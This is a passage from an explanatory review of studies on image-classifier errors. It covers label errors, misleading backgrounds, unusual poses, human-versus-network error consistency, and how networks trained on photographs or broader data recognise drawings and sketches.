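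In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used the new labels to check the mistakes of particular networks. A ResNet-50 misclassified about a quarter of the photographs, and 28% of those had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all photographs. In a group of 66 convolutional networks and vision transformers, every network misclassified the same 1,892 photographs. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object.

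Most of the photographs that every network is marked wrong on have wrong labels, so they are a poor place to look for a shared weakness. The exact share is uncertain. An earlier relabelling put it at 69%, but it agrees with the new annotation about whether a label is right for only 86% of photographs. When a label is wrong, the network's answer may be wrong too. Where the new annotation gave a photograph a single class that differed from the original label, EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, chose the new class only 36.7% of the time.

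For *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues had five reviewers examine all 676 apparent mistakes that a network called ViT-3B made on part of ImageNet. The reviewers judged 298 to be correct answers, unclear cases or labelling errors, and sorted the 378 real mistakes into four kinds.

| Kind of mistake | Example | Share of 378 |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing two similar classes | A kuvasz, a white dog, labelled as a Great Pyrenees, another white dog | 64.0% |
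| Naming a class similar to an object that isn't on ImageNet's list | A chinchilla labelled "hamster" | 14.3% |
| Spurious correlation | A desk with a mouse and a monitor labelled "desktop computer", with no computer in view | 13.8% |
| Unusual example of its class | A stove labelled "hamper" | 7.9% |

The panel judged that 40.7% of the 378 mistakes would be obviously wrong to a person who knew the class definitions. In one of these, the network labeled a photograph of a hammer standing upright outdoors as a shovel. Vasudevan and colleagues found that the ten training photographs the network represented most similarly to this one all showed shovels standing upright outdoors.

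ViT-3B is a vision transformer, so these shares may not hold for convolutional networks. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) replaced the panel with a program and covered 962 networks, including convolutional ones from AlexNet to ConvNeXt. The program first accepts any answer that matches something in the picture. It then checks whether the wrong answer and the right one belong to the same group of easily confused classes, and later whether they often appear together in photographs, as ski masks and skis do. If several explanations fit, it chooses the mildest. On the ViT-3B mistakes that it could explain, it agreed with the human panel 73.1% of the time.

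Confusion between similar classes accounted for up to 88% of a network's mistakes on living things and up to 50% on man-made objects. Spurious correlations accounted for up to 15% of the best networks' mistakes on man-made objects. Weaker networks made more mistakes that the program couldn't explain, and these were a larger share of their mistakes. For the best networks, the program explained up to 85% of the mistakes that remained after label correction.

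Peychev and colleagues also compared 28 strong convolutional networks with 79 strong transformers. At equal accuracy, the two groups differed only slightly in their share of unexplained mistakes. The researchers suggest that the convolutional networks may use texture more, but they did not test this.

These audits describe how the wrong answer relates to the picture, but they don't identify which layer caused the error. A network could confuse a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees because its early layers lose some detail of the coat, or because its classifier gives that detail too little weight. Still, most of the mistakes are near misses, so the network had usually extracted enough information to tell roughly what the object was.

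Near misses are compatible with the texture hypothesis, because similar animals have similar fur. The audits have no separate category for texture. The panel would probably have counted the leopard-print sofa as a spurious correlation, along with mistakes caused by an object's surroundings, so the 13.8% doesn't measure how many mistakes come from texture alone.

### Misleading backgrounds

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured how backgrounds affect classification by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. It used nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, so guessing gives about 11% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50s, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on photographs from the nine classes.

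| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The fair comparison is between the second and third rows, because both kinds of picture contain the same traces of cutting and pasting. Changing the class of the background lowered the accuracy of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 by 6 percentage points, and that of other networks trained on ImageNet by up to 14. Replacing the original background with another from the same class had already lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by about 14 points, so the unnatural look of the pictures may have mattered more than the misleading background.

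In the worst case, backgrounds have a much larger effect. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found a background that made a network predict the background's class instead of the object's. Training on objects with random backgrounds raised accuracy on mismatched pictures by 17.3 points, so a network can learn to depend less on the background.

Removing the surroundings also causes mistakes. When Volkov and colleagues cropped each photograph tightly around its largest labelled object, EfficientNetV2's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 79.6%. Some of this loss may instead come from the tight framing, which differs from the full photographs the network was trained on.

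Mistakes caused by backgrounds suggest that the network has learned to associate objects with their surroundings. The background may be a simple texture, such as grass, which the early layers detect correctly. The network's mistake is treating the grass as strong evidence for an insect when another object is in plain view.

### An elephant in the living room

In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Amir Rosenfeld, Richard Zemel and John Tsotsos tested how object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture, respond to an object that doesn't belong in the scene. They cut an object out of one photograph, pasted it at various positions in another, and compared the detectors' output with their output for the unedited scene.

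According to Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, one detector correctly labelled a man, a chair, books and other things in a living room. After the researchers added an elephant to the image, it labelled the chair a couch and no longer detected a cup. When the elephant was in other positions, the detector missed a row of books. It sometimes labelled the elephant correctly, sometimes labelled it a chair or a sheep, and sometimes missed it.

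Some of these mistakes concerned objects far from the elephant, which helps to show where in the network the mistakes arise. Pasting an elephant at one end of the room doesn't change the pixels of a chair at the other end, so early units in a convolutional detector whose receptive fields lie within the chair respond exactly as before. The new answer must come from later units, whose receptive fields cover both the chair and the elephant, or from a later step that compares detections. Tsotsos gives a similar explanation, that near the top of the network any feature at any position can interfere with any output.

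This is good evidence against claim (b) for those mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the detector had learned that elephants and living rooms rarely appear together. The elephant might disturb the later layers just because it is large and adds many strong activations. Pasting an abstract shape of the same size in the same places would help to separate the two explanations. The detectors also perform a different task from the classifiers in the audits, and a photograph with an elephant pasted into it isn't an ordinary photograph.

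### Familiar objects in strange poses

*Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) found that networks are easily fooled by familiar objects turned to unusual angles, such as a vehicle lying on its side, even when the surroundings aren't misleading. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the method as an attack in which the attacker may turn a three-dimensional object as far as they like. A program renders the object as a picture, and the attacker uses the network's weights to search for a pose that produces a wrong label. This search finds failures efficiently, but it can't show how often they would occur in photographs people take.

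Errors on unusual poses are a problem for the simplest form of Khurshudov's account. If networks relied only on patches of characteristic texture, turning an object should do little harm, since its paint or fur stays the same. But a convolutional filter responds to a pattern at a particular angle, and turning an object also rotates its edges and stripes. A bus seen from below may show none of its usual parts. A network could therefore fail because either the whole outline or the local details are unfamiliar. The experiment points to poses that are rare in the training photographs, rather than to low-level features or associations between objects.

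### Whether people make the same mistakes

A network might use the same strategy as people and simply carry it out less well. If so, the two should tend to fail on the same pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested this with a measure called error consistency. Two observers who are both usually right will agree on many pictures by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

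c_exp = p_1 × p_2 + (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2)

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here p_1 and p_2 are the two observers' accuracies, and c_obs is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a person and a network each classify 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the pictures. The table shows three possible results at this accuracy.

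| Both wrong | Both right | Same outcome | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pictures | 64 pictures | 68% | 0 |
| 10 pictures | 70 pictures | 80% | 0.375 |
| 20 pictures | 80 pictures | 100% | 1 |

Geirhos and colleagues applied this to 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. On ordinary photographs in 16 broad categories, people and networks were both right about 96% of the time, which leaves few mistakes to compare. The main results therefore come from three harder image sets from the earlier texture-bias study: edge drawings, silhouettes, and pictures whose shape and texture conflict.

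| Pair of observers | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | Well above chance |
| Two networks | Higher than between people, on all three sets |
| A person and a network | Close to 0 on conflict images and edge drawings |

The networks had different designs but were trained on the same photographs, which may explain their agreement. CORnet-S, which has feedback connections and was modelled on the visual cortex, behaved much like an ordinary ResNet-50.

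The near-zero values suggest that different pictures are difficult for networks and for people, at least when the pictures are unusual. κ records only whether an answer is right, so it can't show what a network uses instead or where it goes wrong. If a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it a clock, κ counts the two as agreeing. Applying the measure to all of ImageNet would also require corrected labels, since two networks that give the same sensible answer to a mislabelled photograph would appear to share a mistake.

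### The smallest recognisable crop

People can recognise an object from a surprisingly small piece of a photograph. Ullman and colleagues (2016) looked for crops that people could recognise, but that became unrecognisable when made slightly smaller or blurrier. *The Notorious Difficulty of Comparing Human and Machine Perception* (Borowski, Funke and colleagues, 2019) reports that people recognised two such crops, of an airplane and a ship, 88% and 79% of the time, but recognised the slightly reduced versions at most 22% of the time. This sudden drop is called the recognition gap. Ullman and colleagues found no such gap in the computer models they tested on the same crops, and concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lack.

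Borowski and colleagues reply that the comparison was uneven, because the crops came from a search for the point where people fail. A network may fail just as suddenly at a different point. Suppose people can recognise a ship in a crop 15 pixels wide but not 14, while a network can recognise it at 30 pixels but not 29. In a test with crops of 15 and 14 pixels, the network would recognise neither, so only people would show a large gap between the two.

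They therefore let a network based on VGG choose its own crops. The network's recognition gap was about as large as the human one. In two examples, an eagle and a bike, its probability for the correct label fell from at least 99% to at most 12% after the crop was slightly reduced. So the absence of a gap in the original test is not good evidence that networks lack a process that people have. The new result doesn't show that networks and people use the same features, since their crops may depend on different details.

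The same paper gives an example of how similar performance can come from different strategies. A network based on ResNet-50 learned to tell closed contours from open ones, and still could when the researchers replaced straight lines with curved ones. It failed when they changed the colour or thickness of the lines, which suggests that it had not understood closure. A BagNet limited to patches 33 pixels wide reached almost 90% accuracy on the task without following any contour around, by relying on local clues, especially the edges near the loose ends of an open line.

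## Drawings and cartoons shown to networks trained on photographs

Drawings and cartoons test claim (c) from the first section, that networks trained on photographs cannot recognise abstracted depictions. Comparing these networks with people is fair only if people can recognise drawings without practice.

### How well people recognise drawings

In the best-known study of whether people need practice to recognize drawings, published in 1962, Julian Hochberg and Virginia Brooks described a boy who had seen almost no pictures by the age of 19 months and had learned the names of things from toys and other solid objects. He could name familiar objects in both line drawings and photographs. This suggests that people don't have to learn to recognize drawings as a separate skill, though one child can't show how general the ability is. The boy had also seen solid objects move and turn, which a network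 trained on still photographs never sees.

Irving Biederman and Ginny Ju (1988) found that adults identify objects in simple line drawings about as quickly and accurately as in colour photographs. *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition* reports that, in brain recordings, information about an object's category emerges about as fast for abstract drawings as for colour photographs, which suggests that the brain needs no additional mechanism to recognise drawings.

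People sometimes misidentify rough sketches. In the TU-Berlin collection of 20,000 crowd-sourced sketches of everyday things in 250 categories, people choose the right category 73.1% of the time.

### Safety pins and hooks

In *On the Performance of GoogLeNet and AlexNet Applied to Sketches*, Ballester and Araujo (2016) tested two networks trained on ImageNet on 720 TU-Berlin sketches, 80 of each of nine subjects. The networks gave mostly the same few labels whatever the sketch showed, though Ballester and Araujo had expected them to do about as well as people. "Hook" was among GoogLeNet's ten most probable labels for 711 of the sketches, and "safety pin" was among AlexNet's for 631. Other common labels were "corkscrew", "necklace", "stethoscope" and "envelope".

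Ballester and Araujo also recorded how far down the list of 1,000 labels the right answer came. They counted any suitable ImageNet label as right, so a sketch of a dog had 118 right answers and a sketch of a horse had only one. This affects what counts as a good rank. If k right answers are scattered at random through 1,000 labels, the highest of them comes on average at position

(1,000 + 1) / (k + 1)

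The last column of the table gives this figure for each subject. It is about 500 for a horse and about 8 for a dog.

| Subject | Right labels | AlexNet, mean rank | GoogLeNet, mean rank | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 60 | 27 | 42 | 16 |
| Dog | 118 | 83 | 188 | 8 |
| Car | 5 | 133 | 183 | 167 |
| Airplane | 3 | 196 | 377 | 250 |
| Ship | 1 | 343 | 403 | 500 |
| Cat | 5 | 387 | 276 | 167 |
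| Truck | 3 | 422 | 322 | 250 |
| Frog | 3 | 711 | 603 | 250 |
| Horse | 1 | 724 | 780 | 500 |

Ballester and Araujo say the networks did better than random guessing on average, and suggest that birds and dogs did best because ImageNet has so many examples of them. The last column casts doubt on both claims. Birds and dogs also have the most right labels, so they would rank higher even in a random list. For all five animals, both networks ranked the right answer lower than a random list would. The comparison is rough, because a network tends to move all its dog labels up or down together, but the sketches seem to have made both networks rate animals as less likely.

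Ballester and Araujo think the networks gave wrong answers such as "safety pin", "hook" and "corkscrew" because they confused the thin lines of a drawing with these thin objects. VGG-19 made a similar kind of mistake with Baker and colleagues' outline drawings, which it often labelled "envelope". If Ballester and Araujo are right, the early layers detect the lines correctly, and later layers treat them as parts of a metal object.

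The bird sketches that AlexNet ranked best had slightly more realistic proportions, more detailed feathers and some texture. AlexNet's top answer was correct for a few bird sketches. But the worst-ranked birds did not look very different, and a person could easily recognise them too.

### One researcher's cats

The informal test on Filip Piekniewski's blog (2016) used five images of cats. He drew four, ranging from a very abstract cat to the best cat he could manage, and made the fifth by inverting the best one to white lines on black. He counted any of ImageNet's five classes of domestic cat as correct. VGG-16 labelled the abstract cat a fire screen, while Piekniewski's two-year-old daughter had no doubt that it was a cat.

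The networks did little better on the best drawing. VGG-16 labelled it "Egyptian cat" with a probability of only 5%, and gave the same probability to zebra and triceratops. ResNet-50 labelled the same drawing a dalmatian, with a probability of 74%, and the inverted version a jaguar, with 28%. The commercial service Clarifai tagged the best drawing as a cat, but "cat" was only its seventh keyword.

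Piekniewski then cut a photograph of a cat into pieces and moved them apart. ResNet-50 still labelled the result a tabby, with a probability of 91%. He concluded that networks rely only on textures.

The test is weak. It used one animal, one person's drawings and one cut-up photograph, so it can't show how often networks fail. The conclusion about texture also goes too far, because pieces of a photograph can contain whole eyes and ears as well as fur. The result also depends on how small the pieces are, as Burgert and colleagues' shuffling test showed. Piekniewski himself expected that the right training set would greatly help networks recognise sketches.

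### Larger collections of drawings

Researchers have since built much larger test sets. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50,000 images, 50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The team searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, kept only black-and-white results, and removed irrelevant pictures by hand. If a class had fewer than 50 images left, they added flipped and rotated copies.

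AlexNet labelled 12.0% of the drawings correctly. That is far below its accuracy of around 57% on photographs, but about 120 times the 0.1% expected from guessing. Some of what a network learns from photographs therefore also works on drawings, at least on fairly detailed ones like these. Among the mistakes that Wang and colleagues picked out, AlexNet labelled a stethoscope "hook" and a tricycle "safety pin", apparently because part of each drawing was curved like the object named. It also labelled an Afghan hound "swab", meaning a mop, with a probability of 74%.

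Training on stylised images raises the score, but it remains low. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) reports 17.6% for an AlexNet trained this way and 10.3% for its own ordinary AlexNet.

ImageNet-R (R for "renditions") is more varied. ImageNet's annotators were originally told to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings. For *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues collected cartoons, graffiti, embroidery, origami, tattoos, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, mainly by searching Flickr. Paid annotators and graduate students then checked the labels. The dataset has 30,000 images, including drawings from ImageNet-Sketch.

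ResNet-50 correctly classified 92.1% of ordinary photographs from these 200 classes, but only 36.1% of the renditions. ResNet-152, which has about three times as many layers, reached 41.3% on the renditions. Pretraining ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with about ten times as many labelled images raised its score to only 37.2%. Adding depth or more images of a similar kind therefore left most of the gap.

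ImageNet-R mixes drawings with other renditions, including photographs of plush dogs and stone lions. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) presents another set, ImageNet-D, which separates sketches, clip art, paintings and quick doodles. Results on ImageNet-R correlated above 0.8 with results on every group except the one closest to ordinary photographs. ImageNet-R scores are therefore a reasonable guide to which networks perform better on drawings, but not to how well they perform on any one style.

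### Filtered photographs

In *ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing*, Salvador and Oberman (2022) made two datasets from ImageNet photographs. For ImageNet-Cartoon, they used a generative network to give the photographs the look of a cartoon, so the dataset contains no cartoons by artists. For ImageNet-Drawing, they used simple image processing to turn the photographs into coloured pencil drawings. The table shows their results for three convolutional networks and, for comparison, a vision transformer.

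| Network | Photographs | Cartoon filter | Pencil filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 39.1% | 15.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 54.0% | 23.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.3% | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 81.1% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

ConvNeXt-S, a much newer convolutional network, kept 83% of its accuracy with the cartoon filter and 54% with the pencil filter, while ResNet-50 kept 71% and 31%. The newer network's advantage was therefore proportionally larger on filtered images than on photographs. It also did about as well as the transformer, so convolution is not an obvious disadvantage here.

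ConvNeXt-S's 69% is its accuracy on filtered photographs, which are a much easier test than drawn cartoons. A filter changes the surface of the image but keeps the animal's pose and proportions and the room or meadow behind it. A cartoonist may double the size of the eyes, stand the cat on its hind legs and leave the background blank.

A pencil filter cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to 24%. The filter keeps the objects' outlines, so the drop must come from the changed surface, not from bad drawing. Either the network relied on the original texture or the pencil marks disrupted its processing.

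People also find some filtered photographs difficult, though less so than networks do. In *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025) trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on faces, then tested both networks and people on pictures of ten celebrities. On slightly blurred grey photographs, people scored 97.1% and the networks 96.7%. When the researchers reduced the pictures to pure black and white, people fell to 76.2% and the networks to 37.5%. Reversing black and white as well lowered the scores to 53.1% and 18.0%, compared with 10% for guessing.

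### The same 42 objects drawn three ways

Test scores show that networks fail on drawings, but not where in the network the failure occurs. Evidence from inside the networks at first seemed to contradict the scores. Judith Fan, Daniel Yamins and Nicholas Turk-Browne (2018) had argued in *Common object representations for visual production and recognition* that a network trained on photographs represents photographs and drawings of objects in a similar way. This made it hard to explain why such a network would mistake a drawn bird for a hook.

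Singer, Seeliger and Hebart (2020), in *The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks*, set out to reconcile the two findings. A fuller account followed from Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022), in *From photos to sketches*. They chose 42 objects, half of them natural and half man-made, and used three pictures of each:

- a photograph, cut out from its background
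- a line drawing by a professional artist, with contours close to those in the photograph
- a sketch by the same artist, with less detail and with distorted contours and proportions

In an online experiment, 480 people named the objects in pictures, using one word for each. Each person saw only one kind of picture, so nobody could recognise a sketch from having seen the photograph. The researchers used three versions of VGG-16: one with ordinary ImageNet training, one trained on stylised images, and one they had fine-tuned on drawings.

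| | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| VGG-16, ordinary training | 79% | 14% | 2% |
| VGG-16, stylised training | 79% | 50% | 14% |
| VGG-16, later layers retrained on drawings | 86% | 79% | 21% |

Of the 42 objects, the network recognised six as drawings (14%) and one as a sketch (2%). People were almost as good with drawings as with photographs and only slightly worse with sketches. Training on stylised images more than tripled the network's score on drawings, which suggests that reliance on texture was part of the problem. Its improvement on sketches, from one to six, was too small to be statistically reliable.

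### Comparing how a layer arranges objects

Singer and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam used to compare networks with brains, to find where in a network photographs and drawings are represented differently. For each layer, they tested whether the pattern of similarities among its responses to the photographs matched the pattern among its responses to the drawings.

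For each pair of photographs, the researchers calculated the dissimilarity between the layer's two patterns of activation:

dissimilarity = 1 − r

Here r is the correlation between the patterns, so identical patterns have a dissimilarity of 0. With 42 objects there are 42 × 41 / 2 = 861 pairs, so the photographs give one list of 861 dissimilarities and the drawings give another. The similarity between photographs and drawings is the rank correlation of the two lists, which depends only on how the numbers rank within each list. An invented example with three objects shows how this works.

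| Pair | Dissimilarity, photographs | Dissimilarity, drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dog and hammer | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Cat and hammer | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The numbers differ, but the pairs rank in the same order in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1. In both kinds of picture, the layer's response to a cat is more similar to its response to a dog than to its response to a hammer.

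VGG-16 has five blocks of convolutional layers, each followed by a pooling layer, and then three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The arrangements of photographs and drawings had little in common in the raw pixels. Their similarity rose to a high level at the fourth pooling layer, then fell sharply towards the output. The similarity between photographs and sketches rose and fell in the same way but was lower, and it was close to zero in the last layer before the classifier. But drawings and sketches remained similar to each other.

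Much of the early rise in similarity doesn't come from learning, because a VGG-16 with random weights showed a comparable rise up to the fourth pooling layer. Training made photographs and drawings somewhat more similar in a few of these layers. But the similarity stayed high to the end in the untrained network, so the late fall results from training on photographs. A network with only convolutional layers also showed a fall, though a weaker one, so fully connected layers don't fully explain it.

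A linear classifier trained on the late layers' activations for some of the drawings could tell, more often than chance, whether other drawings showed natural or man-made things. The network's arrangement of the drawings also somewhat resembled people's, which the researchers measured by showing 742 people three objects at a time and asking which was the odd one out. Singer and colleagues conclude that training shifts drawings to a different region of the network's activations without destroying the information about what they show.

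### What similar arrangements can hide

A layer could arrange photographs and drawings identically and still represent them with different units. If photographs activated only units 1 to 10 and drawings only units 11 to 20, with each object producing the same pattern in both groups of units, the rank correlation would be 1. But a later layer that had learned to use only units 1 to 10 would receive no signal from a drawing.

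Singer and colleagues' own results show this problem. They trained a linear classifier on photographs to separate natural from man-made things and applied it, without retraining, to drawings and sketches. It did no better than chance in any layer, including the fourth pooling layer, where the arrangements were so similar. Only a classifier trained on drawings and tested on sketches transferred. The training sets had only a few dozen pictures, but that was enough when the test pictures were of the same kind. So the study does not show that this VGG-16 has a high-level representation of objects that is stable across photographs and drawings.

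Another method compares a photograph directly with drawings of different objects. For *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) made photographs, line drawings and minimal cartoons of 24 things. The cartoons used only lines, triangles, rectangles and ellipses, so a fish could be an ellipse with a triangle for its tail. For each photograph, they ranked the 24 cartoons by how close a network's activations for each cartoon were to its activations for the photograph. The right cartoon should come first, and its average rank in a random order would be 12.5.

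The study applied the same measure to the other pairings of formats. The best network, a version of DINOv3 trained on about 1.7 billion images, had an average rank of 2.2. None of the convolutional networks or transformers reached the perfect score of 1, and those trained on the standard ImageNet collection did worst across the three experiments. The study assumed a human score of 1 because people recognise the cartoons easily, but did not measure it, so the size of the gap between people and networks is uncertain.

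### Retraining only the later layers

Singer and colleagues also ran the retraining test proposed in the first section for claim (b), that mistakes start at the low-level stage. They froze every layer of VGG-16 up to the fourth pooling layer, so ten of its thirteen convolutional layers kept the weights learned from photographs. They retrained the remaining layers on ImageNet-Sketch, which is far smaller than ImageNet, with its more than a million photographs.

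The retrained network recognised 79% of the artist's drawings, up from 14%, and did no worse on photographs than before. The artist had made the drawings for the study, so the network had not seen them before. They are therefore a better test than held-out images from ImageNet-Sketch, some of which may be flipped copies of training images.

This is strong evidence against claim (b) for detailed line drawings. The frozen layers already passed on enough information to recognise most of the drawings, but the later layers failed to use it correctly. The result doesn't depend on the similarity analysis, because retraining can use the information whichever units it is in. It also doesn't show that the frozen layers had learned anything useful about drawings, since random filters might have preserved enough information too. Freezing the early layers of an untrained network would show how much the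 features learned from photographs contribute.

A unit in VGG-16's fourth pooling layer has a receptive field 100 pixels wide, by the recursion in the first section, which is less than half the width of the image. The frozen layers can therefore supply curves and parts of objects, but any unit that responds to a larger object as a whole must be in the layers that Singer and colleagues retrained. The network could have reached its score of 79% because those layers learned to use whole outlines, or because they learned only to give the parts in a drawing the right weight.

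The retrained network still recognised only nine of the 42 sketches, while people recognised 90%. Singer and colleagues suggest that the retrained layers had little practice with rough sketches, because ImageNet-Sketch consists mostly of detailed drawings, or that recognising a very simplified picture may need some form of global shape processing that ordinary convolutional networks lack. Claim (b) is also still possible, because the frozen layers may lose information that is needed to recognise a distorted sketch but not a careful drawing. Retraining the same later layers on rough sketches, and then retraining the whole network on them, would help to distinguish these explanations.

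## Drawings and cartoons after broader training

Convolutional networks trained on photographs recognise few drawings. The cause could be a limit of convolution or the near absence of drawings from the training images. Researchers can separate the two explanations by training the same type of network on different images.

### Networks trained on sketches

The survey *Deep Learning for Free-Hand Sketch* (2020) calls Sketch-a-Net the first deep convolutional network designed for freehand sketches. In *Sketch-a-Net that Beats Humans* (2015), Yu, Yang and colleagues trained it on two thirds of the TU-Berlin sketches, about 53 for each of 250 categories, and tested it on the rest. It labelled 74.9% correctly, compared with 73.1% for people.

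The filters in its first layer are 15 pixels wide, compared with 11 in AlexNet. Yu and colleagues reason that texture can show whether a small round patch in a photograph is an eye or a button, but sketches have no texture, so a filter needs to cover more of the surroundings. To convey the order of the strokes, they divided each sketch into early, middle and late strokes and gave the network six images: each group alone, two combinations of two groups, and the finished sketch. They also combined five networks, each trained on sketches blurred to a different degree.

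| Network | Correct on new sketches |
|---|---|
| AlexNet trained on photographs, with a new classifier trained on sketches | 67.1% |
| AlexNet trained on sketches | 68.6% |
| One Sketch-a-Net, finished sketch only | 72.2% |
| One Sketch-a-Net, with stroke order | 72.6% |
| Five Sketch-a-Nets, with stroke order | 74.9% |
| People | 73.1% |

Adding stroke order raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. A single convolutional network given only the finished sketches came within a percentage point of human accuracy, so convolutional networks can recognise rough sketches.

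The first row is also evidence against claim (b), that mistakes start at the low-level stage. The researchers left the photograph-trained layers unchanged and trained only a new classifier on the activations of a late layer. This classifier did almost as well as an AlexNet trained entirely on sketches, so the photograph-trained layers had preserved much of the information needed to tell 250 kinds of rough sketch apart. Singer and colleagues' retraining experiment had shown this clearly only for careful drawings. However, neither experiment included a comparison with an untrained network.

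The network's lead over people comes partly from its training on the categories. The collection has separate categories for seagulls, pigeons, flying birds and standing birds. The network averaged 42.5% on these four, and people averaged 24.8%. People identified 2.5% of the seagulls and mistook most of the others for other birds. The network had learned from the training sketches how the people who drew them used these labels. The four categories contribute (42.5 − 24.8) × 4/250, or about 0.3 points, to its overall lead of 1.8 points.

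### Networks trained on simplified pictures

Li and Jiao (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on Abstract Images and Visual Representations Learned from Them*, trained convolutional networks on photographs rebuilt from simple shapes. A program starts with an empty canvas and adds triangles, ellipses and other shapes one at a time, choosing each to reduce the difference in pixel values from the photograph. The result is a few blocks of colour after ten shapes and looks much like the photograph after 1,000.

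Li and Jiao used 60,000 photographs in 100 classes. They trained a separate ResNet-50 at each level of simplification and tested it on new pictures at the same level.

| Shapes per picture | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% |
| 30 | 43.8% |
| 100 | 57.1% |
| 1,000 | 68.6% |
| Original photographs | 72.1% |

On pictures with 100 shapes, which leave almost no fine texture, the network reached 79% of its accuracy on photographs. Even with ten shapes, it did far better than the 1% expected from guessing. Twelve people rated how confidently they could recognise the objects, and their average rating for pictures with 30 shapes was only about 2 out of 5. They did not have to name the objects, so their ratings can't be compared directly with the network's accuracy.

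What the networks learned was also useful for photographs. Li and Jiao used the networks as starting points for a system that marks which pixels of a photograph belong to which object. The system scored 38.5 out of 100 on intersection over union when it started from random weights, 45.1 when it started from the network trained on ten-shape pictures, and 50.5 when it started from the one trained on photographs.

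These pictures differ from cartoons because the program copies colours and positions from the photograph. A ten-shape picture of a boat may still have a blue lower half, which is a good clue to "boat" even if nothing in the picture looks like one. A cartoonist keeps what makes the object recognisable and often leaves out the background. The experiment therefore shows that convolutional networks can learn to classify pictures without fine detail, but it is weaker evidence that they can recognise objects from a cartoonist's abstractions.

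### Training on captioned images

CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images, including drawings, logos and paintings as well as photographs. To classify an image, CLIP compares its activations for the image with those for a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the closest match.

A version trained by OpenAI correctly labels 63.4% of ImageNet's photographs, 42.3% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch and 69.2% of the renditions in ImageNet-R. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labels more of the photographs, 76.1%, but only 36.1% of the renditions. Broader training is therefore associated with much better recognition of renditions, even in a network that is worse at photographs.

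This version of CLIP processes images with a vision transformer, so the comparison changes the architecture as well as the training. But architecture probably matters less. Fang and colleagues (2022) compared networks by their effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on drawings − accuracy expected from the score on photographs

The expected accuracy is based on networks trained on ImageNet, whose accuracy on drawings rises roughly linearly with their accuracy on photographs. If this trend predicts 15% accuracy on drawings and a network scores 40%, its effective robustness is 25 points. Fang and colleagues found that networks trained on the same images had similar effective robustness despite different architectures and training methods. Further evidence comes from a convolutional version of CLIP, in which one unit responds to both photographs of spiders and drawings of Spider-Man.

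### Removing images that resemble the test

CLIP may have succeeded because it learned to recognise objects however they are depicted, or only because its training set contained the test drawings or close copies of them. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings. A network trained on this collection recognised 35% of the drawings that had no similar training image and up to 69% of those with near-duplicates.

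The researchers then trained CLIP again without the web images that were more similar to a test drawing than any image in ImageNet's training set was. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing an existing CLIP network's activations for them. For example, if the closest ImageNet image to a drawing of a violin had a similarity of 0.6, they removed every web image whose similarity to that drawing was above 0.6.

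They started with about 200 million web images plus ImageNet's training set, and each network was a vision transformer of the type ViT-B/32.

| Images removed before training | Photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| 8.3 million close to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| 5.7 million close to ImageNet-R | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| 12.4 million close to any of six test sets | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

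Close copies of the test drawings explain only a small part of CLIP's success on ImageNet-Sketch. Removing the training images closest to that set lowered CLIP's accuracy on it by 5.4 points. A network trained only on ImageNet that matched CLIP's accuracy on photographs would be expected to recognise about 14% of the drawings, so CLIP's effective robustness, its lead over such a network, was still about 31 points.

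### Removing drawings altogether

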